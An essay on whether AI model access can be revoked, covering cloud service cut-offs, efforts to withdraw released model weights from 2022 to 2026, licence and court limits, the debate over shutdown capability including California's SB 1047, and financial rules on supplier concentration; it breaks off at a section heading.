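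Even when a government had imposed sanctions, the supplier often had to decide how far they reached. Adobe and Microsoft both first read the sanctions broadly, then resumed or continued service after talking to the government that imposed them. This suggests that some of the disruption was avoidable. But a supplier can face heavy penalties if it keeps serving a customer it should have cut off, while an unnecessary cut-off mostly harms the customer, so it's not surprising that suppliers cut off service before checking whether they have to.

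Parler had several weeks to respond to complaints before AWS cut it off. Nayara, which Microsoft had not accused of breaking its rules, apparently had no chance to respond. A supplier and customer can discuss an accusation of misconduct, whereas a supplier applying sanctions may think the customer has nothing useful to say. Nayara disputed whether the sanctions applied to its contract, but only in court, after it had lost its email.

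No court ordered a supplier to restore service in any of these cases. Parler waited ten days for a ruling and lost. Nayara's petition may have pressured Microsoft, but the judge never had to rule on it. A customer that needs its service back within hours would be unwise to rely on a lawsuit.

Customers recovered fastest when they could use something they already had. WikiLeaks returned to its previous Swedish host. Parler had millions of accounts and no other host ready, so it had to rebuild and find a company willing to accept the controversy. Nayara could get new mailboxes from Rediff, but not the data held by Microsoft. Replacing a hosted AI model would be harder in one respect. Parler owned its software and could run it on another company's computers, but a customer of a closed AI model doesn't have the weights and has to switch to a different model.

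These cases are a poor guide to how often cloud companies cut off customers. They became public because the customer was well known, a politician got involved, or someone went to court. A small business that loses its account and quietly moves to another supplier is unlikely to appear in the news, as is a customer that gives in after a warning.

The best figures come from Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021). In 2020 AWS handled thousands of abuse reports and took action against content or resources in about 75 accounts, out of millions of customers. That would be fewer than one account for every 10,000 customers, but the count leaves out spam, malware and phishing, and it doesn't cover sanctions or unpaid bills. AWS also said it had not terminated any customer over content since 2017, but it classed Parler's account as "suspended" rather than terminated.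 Anyone comparing suppliers' figures would need to know how many customers lost a service they depended on, whatever the supplier called it.

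## Attempts to take back released model weights since 2022

Since 2022, developers and hosting sites have repeatedly tried to withdraw model weights after people had begun downloading them. In each of the best-known cases, copies stayed available elsewhere, although the takedown sometimes made the model much harder to find.

### How copies spread

Most published weights start in a repository, a page on a site such as Hugging Face that holds a model's files and documentation. Anyone who downloads the files can upload them to another page, known as a mirror. Popular models spread quickly. Meta (2024) reported that people downloaded its Llama 3 models more than 1.2 million times in the first week and shared over 600 models derived from them.

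People also share weights through BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader passes pieces of a file to others. There is no central copy to remove, and anyone can repost the link that starts a download, since it is only a short line of text.

Many circulating copies differ from the original. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on much cheaper hardware. Users can also merge a model with another one or train it further, which is called fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, produces a small extra file that people load alongside the original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by changing another model's weights in ways like these, but not if it only uses the same design.

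A hosting site can look for exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash, even if the new version can do nearly everything the old one could. Tse and colleagues describe watermarks and other signals that might let a developer trace derived models, but note that these are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

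| Where the takedown happens | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original repository** | New downloads from that page, including by programs that fetch the model automatically | Mirrors and copies people already have |
| **Mirror** | Downloads from that page, plus exact copies on the same site if the site searches for them | Mirrors on other sites and altered versions |
| **Torrent** | People finding the link on one site | The computers that share the file |
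| **Compressed version** | Downloads of that version | The original and other compressed versions |
| **Fine-tuned descendant** | Downloads of that descendant | The model it came from, and its other descendants |
| **Commercial host** | Use through that company | Other hosts and private copies |

### Takedowns and leaks, 2022 to 2025

On 3 June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a 4chan message board full of racist and other hateful content. Bots running the model had written more than 30,000 posts on the board, according to The Gradient (2022). Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face, where researchers soon objected.

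Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first defended keeping GPT-4chan up. In KCramer's discussion thread *Decision to Post*, he said the model was useful for research and that Hugging Face had turned off the widget that let visitors try it on the page. Critics in the thread replied that people who downloaded the model and used it to post automatically were the greater danger. Hugging Face then rushed out a feature for restricting downloads, and soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. Another user had also uploaded a copy to the Internet Archive on 7 June, four days after the video, according to the archive's record for Kilcher's *GPT-4chan Model* (2022).

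On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. In the United States, a site that promptly removes material after a copyright notice is generally protected from liability for what its users uploaded, so sites have good reason to comply before any dispute over the claim is resolved.

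On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download LLaMA (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, counting llama-dl and all its forks (copies made by other GitHub users). The user who ran llama-dl filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the copyright owner then has 10 to 14 days to start legal action before GitHub restores the content. GitHub restored it, and Meta appears not to have pursued the matter further, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

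Meta might have had difficulty winning in court, because it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. Copyright normally protects human authorship, and weights are the output of an automated calculation. Meta also sent a request to Hugging Face. In a post titled *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero of Hugging Face asked Meta and the repository's owner to make their cases in public if possible.

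The French company Mistral hardly tried to recover its leaked model. In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a compressed model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that some people suspected Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch only suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", according to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024). Other users expanded the compressed files and trained new models from them. The leak also shows that when a company gives customers the weights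 to run themselves, a single employee can make them public.

Microsoft acted much faster that April, deleting the language model WizardLM-2 a few hours after its researchers released it without the toxicity testing the company required. Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. This is probably the best evidence that deleting a model quickly is not enough to take it back, at least when people are eager to try it.

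In late August 2024 the video-generation company Runway removed its Hugging Face repositories, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released almost two years earlier. Runway gave no public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their developers pointed them to another copy, and a community mirror soon replaced the page. The model's licence allowed people to keep sharing it, because it had given them a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy and distribute the model, provided they followed its terms.

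The largest takedown involved tens of thousands of small models. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people in May 2025 because of new laws and pressure from payment processors. Before the ban, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804, about 15 percent, were labeled as models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a similar number of deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, which had been downloaded about 15 million times in total. The great majority depicted women.

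Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people after giving uploaders short notice, and its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". People could not find them by searching for a celebrity's name, so the archivists built a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new location. About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face. The share that survived anywhere must be higher, since the count leaves out other sites and private copies.

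### Evidence that copies persist

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, provide stronger evidence that deleted models still circulate. They collected 3,661 threads from a 4chan board where people request and share sexual deepfakes, covering 41 days from late January to early March 2026. Links in the threads, and in guides that users recommended there, led them to 4,216 models that were still accessible. Publishers had described 1,451 of these as sexual.

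Of the sexual models, 98.7 percent were shared through a single archive that keeps models removed from other sites. About 900 of the models shared through the archive, or 63 percent, had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

This doesn't mean that 63 percent of deleted models survive, because Cui and colleagues started with working links and so could not sample models that had vanished completely. To estimate a survival rate, researchers would have to list models before a takedown and search for the same ones afterwards. Still, the study shows that deletion left this group with plenty of models to use, and that the group relied heavily on one archive, whose name the researchers withheld to avoid advertising it. Closing that archive would probably disrupt the supply more than removing the same models one at a time from Hugging Face or Civitai.

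10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) looked at how widely copies had spread, whether or not anyone had tried to remove them. It searched Hugging Face for language models modified to remove the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Between January 2024 and March 2026 it found 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 compressed versions, or 2.4 for each original. Only 24 percent of those who made the originals also published compressed versions, so after an original is deleted, much the same model is usually still available from other accounts.

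The number of compressed versions per model varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of them, more than nine each, compared with about two each for the rest. Some originals may have no copies. 10a Labs also used a language model to classify the repositories. It did not track what happened after particular removals, so it inferred from where the copies are that these models survive deletion at the source. That conclusion fits the cases above.

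### What a licence can reach

Some developers use licences that let them end a user's rights later. Meta's Llama licences let it terminate the agreement if a user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The Llama 3 licence does not specify any period for fixing a breach before termination, as ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* points out. Llama 4's terms, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, withhold the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. However, the weights still work in the European Union, and they keep working after Meta ends the agreement.

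The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, forbids a list of harmful uses and reserves the licensor's right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License". However, the model files contain no mechanism for doing this, and the weights can be run without contacting the licensor. A developer could distribute the model inside an app that checks for permission, but a user who had the weights could run them in a different program.

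In practice, a licence mostly binds organisations that have accepted it, can be found and have something to lose. A company selling a product built on Llama has contracts and a reputation to protect, and its customers' lawyers may ask about its licences. Someone who downloads the weights from an anonymous mirror may never have agreed to Meta's terms. Copyright could still bind that person, but only if it covers weights, a question Meta left unresolved in 2023.

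Legal notices can work against people who publish openly. In 2026 the Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing models' refusal training, took down its modified Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

Licence terms often disappear when developers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 1.6 million models and traced the more popular ones into about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, a permissive licence replaced the model's restrictive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 232,270 chains running from training data through a model to an application. Applications kept licences written for AI in only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to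 application. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a recognised licence, 314 had dropped the category of licence that StarCoder uses.

These studies compared licence labels, so they can't establish how many developers broke the terms. An application may have one licence for its own code and still pass on the model's restrictions in a separate file. But a downstream user who sees only the permissive label has no reason to suspect that the model's licence forbids uses such as surveillance. Licence paperwork is often incomplete even at large companies. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from major organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found both a licence text and a copyright notice in only seven.

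Hosting sites sometimes enforce other parties' licence terms. A Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, partly because political uses broke the terms of its underlying software. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden*. This kind of enforcement depends on which violations the site notices or chooses to act on.

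Meta has since published at least one model, Muse Glimmer, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence instead of the Llama terms (Willison, 2026). That licence has no clause letting Meta require users to delete their copies because of how they use the model.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models they built with improperly obtained data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, required the company to delete facial-recognition models and algorithms developed from users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with children's data. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models developed from images its facial-recognition system had collected, and to instruct third parties to do the same.

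The FTC could expect these orders to work because the companies knew who had the models and the agency could seek penalties if they disobeyed. The Rite Aid order also covered third parties, but only those Rite Aid could identify. A developer that published a model on Hugging Face would have no list of everyone who held a copy.

Copyright law offers another route, because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether that power extends to a model depends on whether its weights count as a copy of the works used to train it. *Position* (2026) argues that weights can count as a copy. Weights are a stable file, and if someone can extract a protected text from them, filtering the model's output later does not remove the text from the file.

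*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) showed that memorisation varied widely between models, between books and even between parts of the same book, so a model is not simply a copy of everything in its training data. But the paper warned that a court that did find a model to be an unlawful copy might stop its distribution or order copies destroyed. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that publishing weights could also increase a developer's liability, because each copy of the model would also be a new copy of the protected works inside it.

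Two European courts reached different conclusions within a week of each other. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom, but still argued that supplying the model there meant distributing an infringing copy. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

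On 11 November a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models could output the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both the memorisation and the output were reproductions under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay damages. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was not yet final.

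The two cases differed in their facts as well as in the courts' reasoning. Getty did not show that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, whereas GEMA could show that OpenAI's model reproduced the lyrics almost word for word. OpenAI can change or withdraw a model on its own servers. If Stable Diffusion were ruled an infringing copy on appeal, an English court could restrain Stability AI and perhaps commercial distributors in Britain, but it could not remove the weights from computers around the world.

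Companies may also pay a settlement rather than lose a model. In July 2026, a US court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over pirated books the company had acquired and kept. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not the models trained on them.

### Who loses access after a takedown

Takedowns have the most effect on people who look for a model casually, and none on people who already have it and a computer to run it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face can significantly hinder many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded. In the Civitai archive, for example, thousands of models were still available to people who knew about a Discord channel and a special search site, but a newcomer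 searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them.

Figures from 10a Labs suggest that convenience matters a great deal even to software developers. Of 1,643 applications that used models without safety training, 43 percent mentioned Ollama in their documentation, while only 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Ollama lets users install a model with one command. The Dolphin family of models powered 30 percent of the applications, mainly because Ollama offered it by default. If Ollama dropped Dolphin, some developers would probably install it another way, but many might use whatever Ollama offered instead.

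Removing a prolific distributor can also help. Three accounts had published 52 percent of the compressed versions that 10a Labs found. One of them, with 936 versions (about 11 percent of the total), has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Other accounts may have kept copies, and a new distributor could compress the models again, but in the meantime there are fewer places to download them.

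Commercial hosts are easier to pressure than individual users because they need payment processors, paying customers and a legal place of business. Payment companies helped bring about Civitai's ban on content depicting real people, though they held none of the models themselves. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the production of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time. Proposals in 2026 to restrict Chinese open-weight models would likewise be most effective against companies that host them.

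Even a successful takedown may fail to stop the harm, because people can switch models. Cui and colleagues found that 56 percent of the sexual deepfakes in their sample depicted people who were not celebrities. Few such people have a model made specifically to depict them, but users could animate a single photograph with a general-purpose video model such as Wan, which produced about two thirds of the videos. Civitai's ban on models of particular people does not affect that method. In July 2026, more than a year after the ban, researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics found that Hugging Face was still hosting tools that could make sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

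## The argument over revocability as a safety requirement, 2022 to 2025

Takedowns rarely recover copies of a model, so a developer that wants to be able to withdraw one has to plan for it before release, usually by keeping the weights to itself. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers, US officials and California legislators argued over whether developers of the most capable models should have to keep the ability to withdraw them. Both sides largely agreed that publishing weights is irreversible. They disagreed about how much harm this ability would prevent and about the drawbacks of leaving it with a few companies.

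### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made an early case for developers keeping the ability to switch off their models. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled connection, usually to the developer's servers, without getting enough information to copy or alter it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The developer sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and withholds the weights so that users can't remove those rules.

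The argument starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information and a tool. A developer that shares the information can't allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones, because anyone who knows enough to run the model can do anything with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online.

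Developers also find it hard to predict what people will do with a model, and hosting lets them withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane considered ways to keep some control over local copies, such as expiring licence keys and weights that work only with a secret key, but thought them less secure than hosting.

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that giving everyone a copy of a model doesn't give everyone a say in how others use it. For example, an employee can't use an AI surveillance system to monitor their boss, even if the software is freely available.

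The second reply is a good answer to the claim that open weights automatically spread power. The first depends on somebody creating the outside body. In the cloud disputes described earlier, the supplier usually decided itself whom to cut off, sometimes under political pressure, and no court made it restore service.

### Why irreversibility matters

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues applied similar reasoning to future models. They accepted that open-sourcing had done more good than harm so far, and that existing models probably could not cause the most extreme harms. But they expected some future models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially", because these models might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

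Seger and colleagues wrote that an open release cannot be undone, and that someone exploiting a flaw in a published model has good reason to refuse a corrected version. Publishing the source code of ordinary software often helps defenders find and fix bugs, but Seger and colleagues expected publishing highly capable models to help defenders less, because the models' flaws take longer to study and are often hard to fix. They suggested staged release and special access for researchers and auditors to preserve some of the benefits of openness.

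The words "at least initially" matter because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but can't undo publication. Delay therefore has some value even if the model eventually proves safe, though researchers and businesses that could have used the weights have to wait.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeated that nobody can recall model weights once a developer has released them. A developer can fully revoke a hosted model only while its weights stay secret, because a thief would still have a working copy after the developer switched off its own service. They warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, though they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

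### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agreed that developers can't withdraw published weights. They argued that this alone does not show that publication is dangerous. What matters is the marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

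1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious the threat is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not shown that open models increased the risk, though this did not mean they were wrong.

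Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use AI too, and a company hosting a closed model would struggle to distinguish attackers from legitimate security testers. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop or phone. Stopping the spread of the general-purpose models was no longer feasible, but they thought a crackdown on the specialised ones was possible and justified. Civitai later carried out such a crackdown, with the mixed results described earlier.

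The low rating for vulnerability searches is now out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues could cite AI agents that had found previously unknown software flaws, and growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. The marginal risk may still be modest because defenders benefit from the same abilities, but the 2024 assessment is too old to show this.

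Another difficulty is that small additions to risk can accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 2 percent together raise it by about 22 percent. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, shows how this could happen. According to Zhang, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its release added little risk, but every later developer can make the same argument from a higher baseline.

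Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The second gap is serious for this debate because a developer can test for known dangers before release, but most needs an off switch for the ones it failed to anticipate.

The US government took a position close to theirs in July 2024. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them or simply promote openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restrictions "at this time" but called on the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and stay ready to act. The NTIA admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*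 (2024).

NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting some kinds of weights later. Such restrictions would cover future releases but do little about models already downloaded, so the monitoring would have to identify a dangerous capability before any developer published a model that had it. Zhang notes that official bodies recognise withholding the most capable weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have not set out a clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

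### Resilience and displaced use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the marginal-risk paper, went further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that governments should mainly build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to limit who can get powerful AI. In their view, limits work only if every capable developer complies, which becomes harder to ensure as training gets cheaper. Limits also make society rely on a few closed models, so a flaw in one can affect every product built on it.

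Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences close to where the harm happens. A model asked to write an email often has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check the sender, links and number of recipients. This defence works whether the fraudster used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all.

The two also expected AI to take decades to spread through the economy. But they recommended resilience partly because it should help even if that forecast is wrong.

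Bengio and colleagues list resilience measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping offline backups and stockpiling vaccines, but find little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related harms. Some take years to build, and a developer might still want to withdraw a dangerous model in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as an additional layer of protection alongside technical safeguards, which seems more sensible than choosing one or the other.

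Restrictions could also backfire. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that people who lose legitimate access to open models may turn to unsupervised copies, foreign providers or smuggled chips, leaving nobody able to monitor what they do. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned about countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those offer no graphics processors, the chips that most large models need.

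Gomes compares three policies. Restriction without a good alternative drives people to less visible channels. Restriction combined with subsidised, monitored cloud access keeps more of them where auditors can see what they do, although determined evaders still leave. He prefers the third policy, which leaves the weights open and puts controls in chips that could verify what they are running and limit unapproved work. This would move the off switch from the model to the hardware, and somebody would still have to decide who controls it. It would also take time, since the chips already in use lack these controls.

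The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting open weights would reduce oversight overall. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples concern hardware and workplace rules, and neither compares how much use moved elsewhere with how much stopped.

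Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable to tampering. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Hosting a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe, but OpenAI could still disable the altered model once it found out.

### California's full-shutdown duty

In 2024 California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down large AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as versions of them modified at great expense. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model, and all copies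 and modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them.

The developer also had to describe in a safety protocol when it would use this power. During a shutdown, it had to consider whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The shutdown requirement was limited to copies "controlled by a developer" after months of objections. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would be discouraged from publishing weights if they had to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. An earlier draft had tried to exclude copies held by others, but the Chamber found the wording unnecessarily hard to interpret.

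The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) set out amendments in June that excluded modified versions of a model from the shutdown requirement if they were outside the developer's control. The amendments also let the developer put a shutdown switch in the hardware running the model rather than in the model itself. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

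The June wording still left a gap because it also applied the duty to "a covered model" without saying who had to control it. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that the requirement would kill open-source AI. Supporters called this a misrepresentation, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) described the text as ambiguous enough to cause genuine confusion. The final version specified who had to control the model.

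Developers could not have shut down copies on other people's computers, so requiring them to do so would have amounted to a ban on publishing the largest models. Excluding those copies from the shutdown duty meant that it covered a smaller share of a model's use as more people downloaded the model. A developer that published a model's weights and stopped hosting it might have almost nothing left to shut down.

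The bill dealt with open models mainly through a separate rule that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers also had to consider how people might modify the model. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish a model that was safe only because of those safeguards.

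Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He did not mention the bill's shutdown requirement, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed it.

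Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was more cautious. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, without requiring them to have that ability. Legislators returned to compulsory shutdown powers in the second half of 2026.

### Estimating what a switch is worth

A simple model, invented here for illustration, helps to show where these positions differ:

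**Benefit of a switch = q × H × T × r × (1 − s)**

**Cost of a switch = m × D**

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| **q** | Chance that someone discovers a serious danger after release | 10% |
| **H** | Harm per month if the model stays in use | $100 million |
| **T** | Months the harm would otherwise continue | 12 |
| **r** | Reachable share of the harmful use | 90% |
| **s** | Share of that reachable use that moves to an equivalent model | 30% |
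| **m** | Chance of a mistaken or coerced cut-off | 4% |
| **D** | Loss to people who depend on the model | $500 million |

Without a switch, the expected harm is 10 percent of $1.2 billion, or $120 million. The switch reaches 90 percent of the harmful use, and 70 percent of that stops for good, so the expected benefit is about $76 million, compared with an expected cost of $20 million. The next table varies only r and s, and gives the benefit in millions of dollars.

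| | s = 0% | s = 30% | s = 60% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 90%** | 108 | 76 | 43 | 11 |
| **r = 50%** | 60 | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| **r = 10%** | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

If r is only 10 percent, the switch is not worth having even when nobody has another model to move to. If r is 90 percent, it is still not worth having when nearly everyone can move to another model. Seger and colleagues were most concerned about models with a high H, while people who make the marginal-risk argument are often claiming that s is high. Resilience lowers H for every model, including those that nobody can switch off.

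The value of s also changes over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If nobody has an equivalent model for six months and then everybody does, the switch prevents harm only during those six months, but at 90 percent reach that is still worth $54 million. NTIA recommended tracking this delay, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

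The reach of a takedown has to be measured by the harm it stops, because counting users can be misleading. Among 1,000 harmful users, for example, 990 casual ones might cause $10 million of damage a month and ten skilled ones $90 million. A takedown that stopped only the casual users would reach 99 percent of the users but only 10 percent of the harm. This is a concern with open models because Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest ones to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, which are also the most likely to have their own copies and computers. Such groups can't keep a copy of a hosted model unless they steal one, though they may find it easier than others to switch to a different model.

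The formula overstates the value of the switch in one respect, because it counts losses to legitimate users only when a cut-off is mistaken or coerced, although they also lose the model when it is justified. In the main example, a company that discovers a danger can prevent $756 million of harm at a cost of $500 million to its users, so it should switch the model off. If s rises to 60 percent, it can prevent only $432 million of harm, so a responsible company might leave the model running.

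In that case the switch prevents nothing, but it could still be misused, since a government could force the company to cut off a customer. As more hospitals, banks and public services depend on a model, D rises and its developer has more reason to hesitate. The formula also leaves out the research, competition and customisation that people lose when a developer withholds its weights to keep the switch. Those losses could be large enough to change the answer for a model whose dangers are modest.

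## Financial rules on dependence on technology suppliers, 2022 to 2026

Financial firms depend on outside companies for much of their computing, and increasingly for AI. Since 2022 the European Union and the United Kingdom have passed laws to keep banks running when a supplier fails or withdraws a service. The laws require banks to plan for this and let supervisors inspect a few of the most important suppliers. Legislators designed the laws mainly for cloud companies, and the laws only partly cover AI developers.

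### Why shared suppliers worry supervisors

Supervisors worry more about many banks losing the same supplier on the same day than about one bank losing a supplier for a day. If ten banks use unrelated suppliers, each with a 1 percent chance of an outage on any given day, the chance that at least five banks have an outage on the same day is roughly one in 40 million. If all ten use the same supplier, the chance is one in 100. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a bank that considers only its own risk has no reason to avoid a supplier that the others use.

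This is concentration risk, the danger that many firms fail together because they rely on the same supplier. Banks also owe each other money, so if one can't send payments, the banks expecting them soon have trouble too. All the affected banks would also be looking for a replacement supplier at the same time, and few companies are large enough to take them on. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

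The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, considered a "defensive shutdown", in which a supplier turns off a working shared service as a precaution against a cyberattack. The Bank also warned of a new kind of concentration if banks come to rely on a handful of AI developers to find and repair flaws in their software. A bank could then lose its best repair tool when it needed to make repairs quickly.

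### What DORA requires of banks

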